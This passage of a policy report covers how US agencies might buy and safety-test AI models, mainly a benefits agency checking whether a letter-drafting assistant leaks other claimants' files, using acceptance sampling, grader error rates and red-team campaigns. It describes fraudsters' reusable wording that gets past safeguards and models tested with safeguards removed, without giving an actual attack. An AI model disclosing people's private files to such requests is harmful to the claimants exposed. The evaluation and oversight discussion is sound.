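Industry's main complaint about the GSA clause was that it held companies responsible for models they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft assumed a contractor owns and runs the model, while most contractors only use someone else's model in their work or build products on it. These contractors can't make the developer reveal how its model works or change its standard terms. The coalition wanted GSA to excuse contractors from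 any breach caused by a developer's refusal to cooperate.

Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. In comments quoted by Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, the company called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI system behaves. Nvidia also objected, arguing that the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never have dealt with the government or received any of its data.

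BSA, a software industry association, wanted to limit GSA's clause to model developers, arguing that service providers would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia wanted obligations to depend on who handles the data. Both arguments have merit, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would be responsible for some risks. For example, if a contractor ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the contractor would be exempt because it didn't develop the model, and the developer would be exempt because it never saw the data. A safety test before purchase largely avoids this problem because the agency can refuse a product that fails, whoever is at fault, and leave the companies to work out who should fix it.

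The coalition warned of heavy reporting and documentation duties and a "chilling effect" on the use of AI. It said contracting officers might add the clause as a precaution to contracts that barely involve AI, contrary to M-25-22's instruction to give vendors clear and specific requirements. Some companies told GSA that they might sell to the government through other agencies' contracts instead. These sellers have an interest in lighter terms, and their comments are much more specific about the burdens than about their dollar cost. Still, the threat to sell through other agencies is plausible, because GSA's clause doesn't bind agencies that buy AI through their own contracts.

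GSA compromised on several of these points. The final clause exempts tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, and sets a "best efforts" standard for vetting AI subcontractors. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and has 72 hours to report a material violation. These changes make the clause easier to comply with, but they also weaken the pressure on developers, because a contractor has a better excuse for noncompliance if it made a serious effort and the developer refused.

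### Suspending a model in daily use

A right to suspend a model at any time is a credible threat only if the agency can manage without the model. Suppose 2,000 employees at the benefits agency use an assistant that saves each of them an hour a day, worth $50. Suspending it costs $100,000 a day, or $6 million if a replacement takes 60 working days to approve and install. A new test then reveals a fault that creates a 10% chance of a data leak during those 60 days. The leak would cost $20 million, so the expected loss from keeping the assistant is $2 million. The agency therefore keeps it and asks the vendor to hurry with a repair. Even if the agency terminated a $4 million order and the contractor paid the maximum of $1 million, switching would cost more than it saved.

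The result changes if the agency already has a second approved model and can switch to it in five days. Suspension then costs $500,000, and the agency should stop using the faulty model that afternoon. An agency that wants its tests taken seriously may therefore gain more by paying for a backup than by negotiating a stronger termination clause.

Agencies will have to get used to changing models in any case, because developers retire them regularly. Zava cites Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would withdraw the model on November 30, 61 days later. An agency that can handle a retirement in two months could presumably handle a suspension too, though with some extra disruption. When a developer retires a model, it usually has a successor ready, and the old model keeps working in the meantime. After a failed safety test, the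 successor may have the same fault, and the agency may need to find another vendor.

The government has shown that it is willing to order agencies to stop using a widely used model, as it did with Claude in early 2026, but that order arose from a dispute over contract terms, not a failed test. Tillipman also describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. Developers have good reason to believe they could lose the government's business by defying it, but much less reason to believe they could lose it over a poor safety score, particularly if the model was popular with the staff who used it.

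## Turning a safety requirement into a pass-or-fail test

The GSA clause lets an agency test a model for safety but sets no passing score. Suppose the benefits agency, which is buying an assistant to draft replies to claimants' letters, decides to set one itself. Its director wants a model that "doesn't give out other people's information". No number of test letters could prove that a leak will never happen, so the purchasing staff set a limit instead. When a letter asks for information from another person's file, the assistant must go along with the request (harmful compliance) less than 1% of the time.

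A 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. If the agency gets 20,000 such letters a year, a model just inside the limit would put someone's private information into nearly 200 draft replies. Staff read the drafts before sending them and would catch some of these errors, though probably fewer once they came to trust the assistant.

### Defining the test

The agency first needs to define the population, the full set of cases that the 1% refers to. It could collect every letter from the past two years in which the writer asked about another claimant, such as a letter from a man who wants his former wife's new address, and draw test cases at random. Ready-made prompts are easier to get but may look nothing like real letters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of text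 similarity, the harmful prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the prompts could still resemble what attackers send. The agency's archive has the opposite weakness, because it contains many letters from curious relatives but few from skilled fraudsters.

The agency also has to define a failure. For example, it must decide whether a draft fails if it confirms that the former wife receives benefits but withholds her address, or if it gives an address that is out of date. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how much such choices affect results. The study ran 13 open models on the prompts from five safety benchmarks, then had each benchmark's scorer rate the same responses. On one set of prompts, a scorer that counts almost any answer as unsafe rated about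 97% of the responses unsafe, while one that looks for specific harmful details rated about 12% unsafe. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, so the agency can't assume that two privacy benchmarks would give the same result. The agency decides that a draft fails if it contains any fact from a file the writer has no right to see, including the fact that the file exists.

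Two trained reviewers or another language model could then apply the definition to every draft. The model is cheaper than the reviewers and makes different mistakes.

The tested product must match the one staff will use, with the same model version, instructions, search tool, filters and access to case files. If the vendor runs the test without the case files, the assistant has nothing to leak and gets a perfect score. The agency should also fix settings such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

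Because of that randomness, the assistant may answer a letter safely once and leak the next time. If it leaks on 0.2% of tries and the tries are independent, then when staff ask for ten drafts of each reply, at least one draft will leak in about 2% of cases. The same model can therefore meet the 1% limit or exceed it, depending on how people use it.

Researchers disagree about how many responses a test needs per prompt, largely because they measure different things. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three. For one small model, a single response matched the majority verdict from 20 responses 92.5% of the time. But a letter would count as safe under a majority verdict even if 2 of its 20 drafts leaked. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of the failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 responses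 per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) considers even hundreds probably too few to understand a model's tendency to misbehave. The agency's staff normally use the first draft, so the agency counts one draft per letter and spends its budget on testing more letters.

The requirement might now read: "The named version of the assistant, using the agency's own tools and settings, must draft replies to letters drawn at random from those in the agency's archive that ask for information from another person's file. Fewer than 1% of first drafts may disclose such information, as judged by two trained reviewers." This wording is more specific than the director's, so two people could test it independently.

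### Acceptance sampling

Factories have a similar problem with batches of parts, because they can't inspect every part. Their solution is acceptance sampling: inspect n items chosen at random and accept the batch if no more than c of them are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a statistics handbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI), gives the formula. If p is the true failure rate, then

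P(pass) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to c

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each term is the chance of seeing exactly i failures, and the sum covers every result that counts as a pass. In NIST's example the inspector checks 52 items and allows three defects. A batch with 2% defective parts passes 98% of the time, and a batch with 10% defective still passes 22% of the time.

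A pass-or-fail test can accept a model that is worse than required (a false pass) or reject one that is good enough (a false fail). Quality engineers call the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a false fail the producer's risk, after the party each error harms.

The simplest plan allows no failures. With c = 0, the formula becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the model passes every case. A model that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of passing 299 cases, so 299 passes with no failures are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, Kaur puts the number at 2,995. Seven of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, but none has as many as 2,995.

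"95% confidence" means that a model at the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how good the models were to begin with. If a hundred vendors each entered a model that fails 1% of the time, about five models would wrongly pass, and no safe model would be among them.

The 299-case test also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the agency's 1% limit, has about a 45% chance of failing at least one case and being rejected. To reject fewer good models without accepting more bad ones, the agency has to test more cases and allow a few failures. If it runs 913 cases and allows up to four failures, it has less than a 5% chance of rejecting that model and less than a 5% chance of accepting one with a 1% failure rate.

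| True failure rate | Chance of passing 299 cases with no failures | Chance of passing 913 cases with up to four failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 52% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The larger test gives developers a stronger reason to improve. Under the 299-case test, a developer that cuts its failure rate from 1% to 0.2% still has only a roughly even chance of passing. Under the 913-case test, the same work raises its chance of passing from 5% to 96%. If the passing model gets the contract, the extra 614 cases nearly double Δp, the term in the developer's decision rule for how much the work raises its chance of winning.

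The agency can also choose a false-pass rate below 5%. Kaur suggests setting the rate by comparing the harm from accepting an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. Cutting the rate to 1% would take 459 clean cases instead of 299. The 160 extra cases are worth running if one leak could put a domestic violence victim in danger.

### Related cases and unreliable graders

These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the staff find only 30 suitable letters and write ten versions of each. A model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so the 300 letters contain less information than they seem to. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

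1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With ten versions and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 300 letters are worth about 158 independent ones. A model that fails 1% of the time would then pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate, but the direction of the error is clear.

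Several responses to the same prompt also form a family. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, which would estimate how often a user sending one of these prompts receives a harmful response.

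Graders make mistakes as well. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how these change the pass mark. If α is the highest failure rate the buyer will tolerate, the share of responses that the grader flags at that limit is

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

where TPR is the share of real failures the grader catches and FPR is the share of good responses it wrongly flags. Suppose the agency's grader catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless drafts. It would flag 2.88% of the drafts from a model at the 1% limit. It would also flag 2% of the drafts from a model that never leaks, and that perfect model would have almost no chance of getting through 299 letters without a flag.

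Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a small set of responses that people have labeled, then lower the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. One of their main illustrations uses a limit of 25% and 100 labeled responses. The method needs far more labels when the limit is 1%. If the agency had labeled 500 drafts, 50 of them real leaks, and the grader had rated 10,000 others, the formula would put the pass mark at about 1.8%. A perfect model would usually fail, because the grader would wrongly flag 2% of its drafts.

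For a limit this low, the agency may do better to have people read all 913 drafts. Or the grader could screen the drafts and people could check the ones it flags, which would remove the false alarms but not the missed leaks. If the grader misses a tenth of the leaks, the zero-failure test would need 332 letters instead of 299. People should also read a sample of the drafts that the grader passes. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, describes a test of how language models recommend homes. Manual checks in that test found made-up answers and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

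### Attackers and rare catastrophes

A random sample measures how often the assistant fails on letters like those in the sample, but a fraudster chooses wording to make it fail. Someone who finds wording that works can reuse it and post it online. The assistant might leak nearly every time a letter contains that wording, while its measured failure rate stays at 0.2%.

The agency therefore needs a separate test in which skilled people try to break the assistant, changing their approach as they learn. Kaur argues that such a campaign counts as one trial, however many letters it involves, because each attempt depends on the last. One campaign can still provide strong evidence. If it would break 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, its failure reduces the odds that the model is weak by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to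 provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also break 85% of strong models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the 90% figure, the agency would have to run the same campaign against a model it already knows to be weak. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

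Sampling can't certify that a model is safe from very rare, catastrophic failures. To show that the model underlying the agency's assistant would help someone make a biological weapon in fewer than one in a million relevant requests, the assistant's developer would need about three million independent cases without a single failure. With Kaur's illustrative budget of 100,000 cases, a model that fails on average once in 100,000 requests would still show no failures 37% of the time. The tester would also need a realistic sample of requests from would-be terrorists, which nobody has.

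Better methods may help somewhat. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes a way to estimate the chance of misbehavior for a given input without using extreme, unrealistic prompts. That could reveal a rare response to a request the tester has thought of, but not a dangerous request that nobody has tried. Kaur also acknowledges that tests that adapt to the model's answers might outperform the limit for fixed tests. For now, a buyer worried about catastrophe needs other evidence, such as a test of whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all. In the agency's case, software that lets the assistant open only the letter writer's file would do more than any sample, because the model couldn't leak anyone else's file.

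### What a second tester needs

If a losing bidder pays another laboratory to repeat the agency's test and that laboratory reaches the opposite verdict, nobody will be able to tell why the results differ unless the agency kept good records.

The main US guidance on this is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. It covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, and CAISI wanted comments from procurement specialists, among others. The draft calls for evaluators to document their settings, share details of the evaluation and qualify their claims, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

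The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of ten members including the US, the UK and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft and gives a more exact list. Evaluators should record:

- the model version and the company that ran it
- the exact version of the test code
- the prompt templates, model settings and scoring method
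- whether the model's safeguards were on
- complete logs from both the model and any automated grader

The company running the model belongs on the list because two cloud providers can offer the same model with different capabilities. For example, one may set a lower limit on input length or compress the model to save money.

Even a perfect record of how a test was run won't guarantee identical answers when the test is repeated. At temperature zero, the model should always choose its most likely next word, but outputs can still vary with how a provider groups requests for processing. The random choice of test cases matters more. If two laboratories each draw their own 299 letters and test a model whose true failure rate is 0.2%, they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even if neither makes a mistake. With the 913-letter test, they would disagree about 7% of the time.

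The contract should therefore specify in advance how close two results must be to agree, and what happens if they don't. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), illustrates the uncertainty in a score with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

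ISED also wants evaluators to hold back a large part of the test set. The second laboratory then needs the grader and confidential access to the same letters or fresh ones from the same archive. NFHA warns that a provider may retire the grading model, which would break the test. The agency can prepare by keeping a set of human-labeled drafts and checking any replacement grader against them.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

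A test can be large, well documented and easy to repeat, and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The experts assessed construct validity, the extent to which a score supports claims about the quality it is meant to represent. Almost every benchmark had a weakness. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

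These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, and only about 8% of the 445 were about alignment, the category closest to safety. The review also left out tests that companies published without peer review. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) looked at 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings in those too. It recommends better probability measures and methods from established risk management.

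*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores rose with ability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. The benefits agency might not care, since an assistant that leaks less because it understands letters better is still safer to use. The correlation matters more if the agency wants its purchasing to influence what developers build. If scores improve with every new model anyway, a developer can meet the requirement by waiting for its next release, without changing its plans. A requirement puts more pressure on developers when it covers behavior that doesn't improve as general ability rises.

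The agency's test has some advantages over a general benchmark because it defines failure narrowly, uses real letters and covers a known use. Once staff are using the assistant, the agency can also check the test by auditing a random sample of their drafts. If the winning model leaked in 0.2% of test drafts but leaks in 3% of real ones, the agency should fix the test before using it to choose another model.

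### When an update requires a new test

A pass applies only to the configuration the agency tested. The evidence is against assuming that a newer model is at least as safe as the old one. The Princeton researchers studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results when someone repeats or rewords a task, improved only slightly. A more accurate model could be less consistent than the one it replaced. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models have since come out, but a buyer would be unwise to apply an old version's pass to a new one.

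The agency should repeat the full test when the vendor changes the model version, the instructions, the filters, the tools or the files that the assistant can open. A new hosting company is also a good reason to retest, but a cosmetic change, such as a new font on the login screen, is not. If fraudsters adopt a new trick, the letters in the archive no longer represent the letters coming in, and the agency needs new test cases even though the model is the same.

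Vendors won't report every change that matters. GSA's seven-day notice rule, for instance, covers only harmful changes that the contractor has identified, and the International Network warns that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model in ways that overall scores don't easily reveal. A short monthly check of 100 letters would help. If an update has raised the failure rate to 5%, the check will catch at least one leak more than 99% of the time. If the rate has risen only to 1%, the chance is 63%. A model still at 0.2% will leak at least once in about 18% of these checks, so a single leak should trigger the full test and not an immediate suspension.

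The full test takes about 152 hours, or nearly four weeks of work for one person, if two reviewers each spend five minutes on each of 913 drafts. Each new test should use fresh letters, in case the vendor has seen the old ones, and the agency should limit retakes, since a bad model will eventually pass if it is retested enough times. When a developer gives two months' notice that it is retiring a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agency has time to test one successor properly and perhaps a second if the first fails.

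## Who runs the tests and how much is published

The benefits agency needs nearly four weeks of staff time to run its 913-letter test once, and it must repeat the test whenever the model changes. It could instead rely on results from the vendor, from an outside laboratory the vendor pays, or from a public body such as CAISI, which could test the product for every agency at once.

The vendor knows the product best and can examine any part of it, but it may lose the sale if it reports a bad result. A laboratory hired by the vendor may be just as skilled and does not depend on the sale, but it could lose the vendor as a client. A public body faces neither risk. However, it has difficulty finding skilled staff and getting access, since no federal law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

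### Vendors reporting on themselves

The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet is a form on which vendors describe their own products to government buyers. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public organizations and hundreds of vendors have used it, and the coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that vendors have answered every question.

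In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers for disclosure on a three-point scale (1 for minimal, 2 for partial, 3 for substantive) and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

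Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some of the other vendors gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret, like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90 percent, but didn't say how many mistakes the reports contained. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so an outsider couldn't have rerun any of the tests.

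The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors knew that other people would read the forms, and several treated them as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain whatever they told an agency. Many had built their products on another company's model and couldn't find out how that company had trained it. Some buyers weren't asking for technical detail. A city finance specialist said that what mattered was whether the product solved the problem.

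Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies shouldn't use the forms for rigorous technical evaluation, and that the coalition shouldn't base its planned quality certification on them alone. They still think the forms are a good way to start a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process", so an agency could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. The researchers want agencies to follow up with independent audits, trials or tests of the system.

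Most of the vendors in the interviews were small firms selling specialized applications, and a company with ten employees has less to report than OpenAI or Google. Frontier developers publish far more in their system cards, but they also choose which results to include, and their competitors read those cards too. The scores measured only how much a vendor disclosed, so even a form with top marks could contain false information.

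### Laboratories that the vendor pays

A developer can give a hired laboratory deep access under a confidentiality agreement, and a laboratory that tests many models can afford specialists that a single agency can't. Vendors already pay private laboratories to test security products under an international scheme called Common Criteria. However, a laboratory that wants to be hired again has an incentive to be lenient.

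Suppose a developer releases four models a year and pays a laboratory $400,000 to test each one. Over three years, the laboratory earns $4.8 million from that developer. If failing a model makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, an honest failing verdict costs the laboratory $2.4 million on average, six times its fee for the test. Now suppose that buyers recheck some of the models the laboratory passes, that a recheck always finds the fault in a bad model, and that being caught passing one would cost the laboratory $20 million in future business. The laboratory then does better financially by failing a bad model if buyers recheck more than 12% of the models it passes. These figures are invented, but buyers can apply the same calculation to a real laboratory.

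Buyers could also remove the incentive by choosing the laboratory themselves and charging the developer a standard fee. The developer then couldn't take its business elsewhere, but the laboratory may feel pressure to please the buyer instead. For example, an agency that has already promised its staff a new assistant may not want it to fail.

Congress has considered licensing such laboratories. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill described in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, would have CAISI license and oversee private organizations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. An unfavorable audit would therefore affect a developer mainly through its customers, and only if they learned the result.

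### CAISI's access to frontier models

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements from 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part.

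Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few buyers could get this access by themselves, and it stops a developer from passing the tests by using a filter made for one customer.

However, the access depends on goodwill, and a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. A dispute would also be awkward for CAISI because the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

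Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, roughly what Anthropic takes in every two hours. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into their system cards, and CAISI does some of its work in secret, so this difference isn't strong evidence that CAISI's testers are worse.

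The law doesn't require agencies or developers to act on CAISI's findings. In 2026 the administration used export controls to temporarily block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

A public tester can also come under political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. By October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The next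 month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

There may be good administrative reasons for all of this. But the government has been fighting Anthropic in court, and if a White House office supervised a test that one of Anthropic's models failed, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the model was unsafe or the company was out of favor. If a rival's model passed, they would suspect favoritism. Congress could write the center's role into law, as it did for the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 1983. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would do so and raise the center's funding to $20 million.

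### Testing for federal buyers

CAISI's closest link to purchasing is its March 2026 agreement with GSA on USAi, GSA's platform for trying models before buying them. GSA says the platform offers chat, code generation, document summarization, and dashboards that track the tools' performance and usage.

Under the agreement, CAISI helps GSA and other agencies work out how to measure a model's performance, security and usefulness in employees' work. The two offices also plan to write guidelines for testing a model before an agency adopts it and to build tools for measuring its performance afterward, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The benefits agency could use both to test several assistants on the platform with its archived letters, reject any assistant that leaks, and keep checking the one it chooses with the same method.

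The announcement doesn't mention a passing score, a list of approved models or a duty to publish results. If 20 agencies each test the same assistant and keep the results to themselves, they'll do the same work 20 times, and a hospital considering the same assistant will learn nothing from it. A shared record inside USAi would at least let federal agencies use each other's results instead of repeating the tests.

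NIST already runs tests that combine secret questions with public results. It has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Buyers can compare products tested on the same photographs, which developers can't memorize in advance.

In July 2026 NIST extended the idea to AI more broadly with its AI Technology Evaluation. The owner of a dataset submits it with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models without letting developers see the data. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty. The program started with results from a single model and three tests, covering quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos.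 NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting a model to do equally well on new data.

None of these is a safety test, but the benefits agency could supply one by submitting its letters as a dataset, with the leak test as the task. It could then get results for several leading models without running the test itself. NIST plans to build in enough security for sensitive government data, though it will accept very few new datasets at first. The agency would still need to check the complete product it was buying.

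Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can decline to be tested. The agency could deal with that by refusing bids from companies whose models have no test result.

Frontier models are harder to test this way than face recognition software, which a developer can send to NIST. A frontier model usually runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. If the tester sends its secret letters there, the developer may be able to read and save them. The tester can have the developer promise not to, or it can run the model on government-controlled computers, as CAISI's agreements allow.

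### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

Publishing test questions lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Suppose the agency mislabels six of its 913 letters, treating the writers as strangers when they are legal guardians entitled to see the files. An assistant that answers all six correctly would be marked as leaking six times, two more than the test allows, and would fail. The vendor's staff could find the mistake in an afternoon if the letters were public, with names changed. If the letters are secret, the vendor learns only that it failed, and the agency may reject the best product on offer.

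But a vendor can also train its assistant on published letters, or do so by accident if the letters end up in text it collects from the internet. The assistant might then get a perfect score and still leak when someone writes a new kind of letter. The agency can't make the letters secret again, so it would have to replace them.

Publishing too much or too little about a test weakens the developer's reason to build a safer model. A developer that can train on the questions can pass easily without making its model safer, while one that knows nothing about the test may decide that the result is luck.

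Testers can keep the questions secret and still publish the rules, the passing score and the results. US policy on frontier models in 2026 has also kept much of that information from the public.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A model above the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

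A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but wouldn't say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day the White House met with companies to go over it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement but smaller AI labs were unhappy with it. The framework was still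 unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, and the two sides also reached an agreement. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the release as a very partial disclosure. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

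CAISI stopped publishing its own work at about the same time. In May the Commerce Department took down the web page announcing its new testing agreements less than a week after posting it, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarized in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November CAISI still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

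Even an excellent classified benchmark can't serve as a procurement-grade evaluation. Most buyers can't see the method or the result, and nobody without a clearance can repeat the test. It also measures hacking ability, which most buyers don't need to know about. The benefits agency wants to know whether its assistant leaks files. A company that defends computer networks might even prefer a model designated as good at hacking.

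Tillipman expects agencies to start favoring developers that take part. If they do, they will be rewarding companies for joining a process whose contents the agencies' own purchasing staff may not know. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

### The security case for secrecy

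Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. A realistic hacking test might include an unfixed software flaw, and publishing the test would reveal the flaw to criminals. The answer key for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could contain dangerous instructions. Detailed results could also show an attacker which model to use and which wording gets past its safeguards. Officials ordered the pause in CAISI's reports amid growing concern about such misuse of AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

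Keeping the threshold secret may also make the benchmark harder to evade. A developer that wanted to avoid the 30-day review could train its model to score just below a published cutoff without making it less capable in practice. The NSA also could not use what it knows about foreign hackers' methods in a public test without revealing that knowledge.

Secrecy doesn't remove the risk entirely, because collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Still, a theft would expose the details to fewer attackers than publishing them would.

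Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause even though he accepted much of the security case. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it and businesses use it to choose products. His example was CAISI's public work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American companies avoid them.

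The British institute's work also suggests that developers can disclose some findings without compromising security. They have published the institute's findings in their system cards, presumably after fixing the worst problems or deciding the descriptions were too general to help an attacker.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework's rules. The government could publish how a company challenges a designation, or what makes an organization a trusted partner, without revealing how to hack anything. An official quoted by The Next Web said that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but didn't claim that everything withheld was dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, so the companies with the most to gain from influencing the rules know more about them than the customers who might want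 to rely on the result.

### Publishing part of a test

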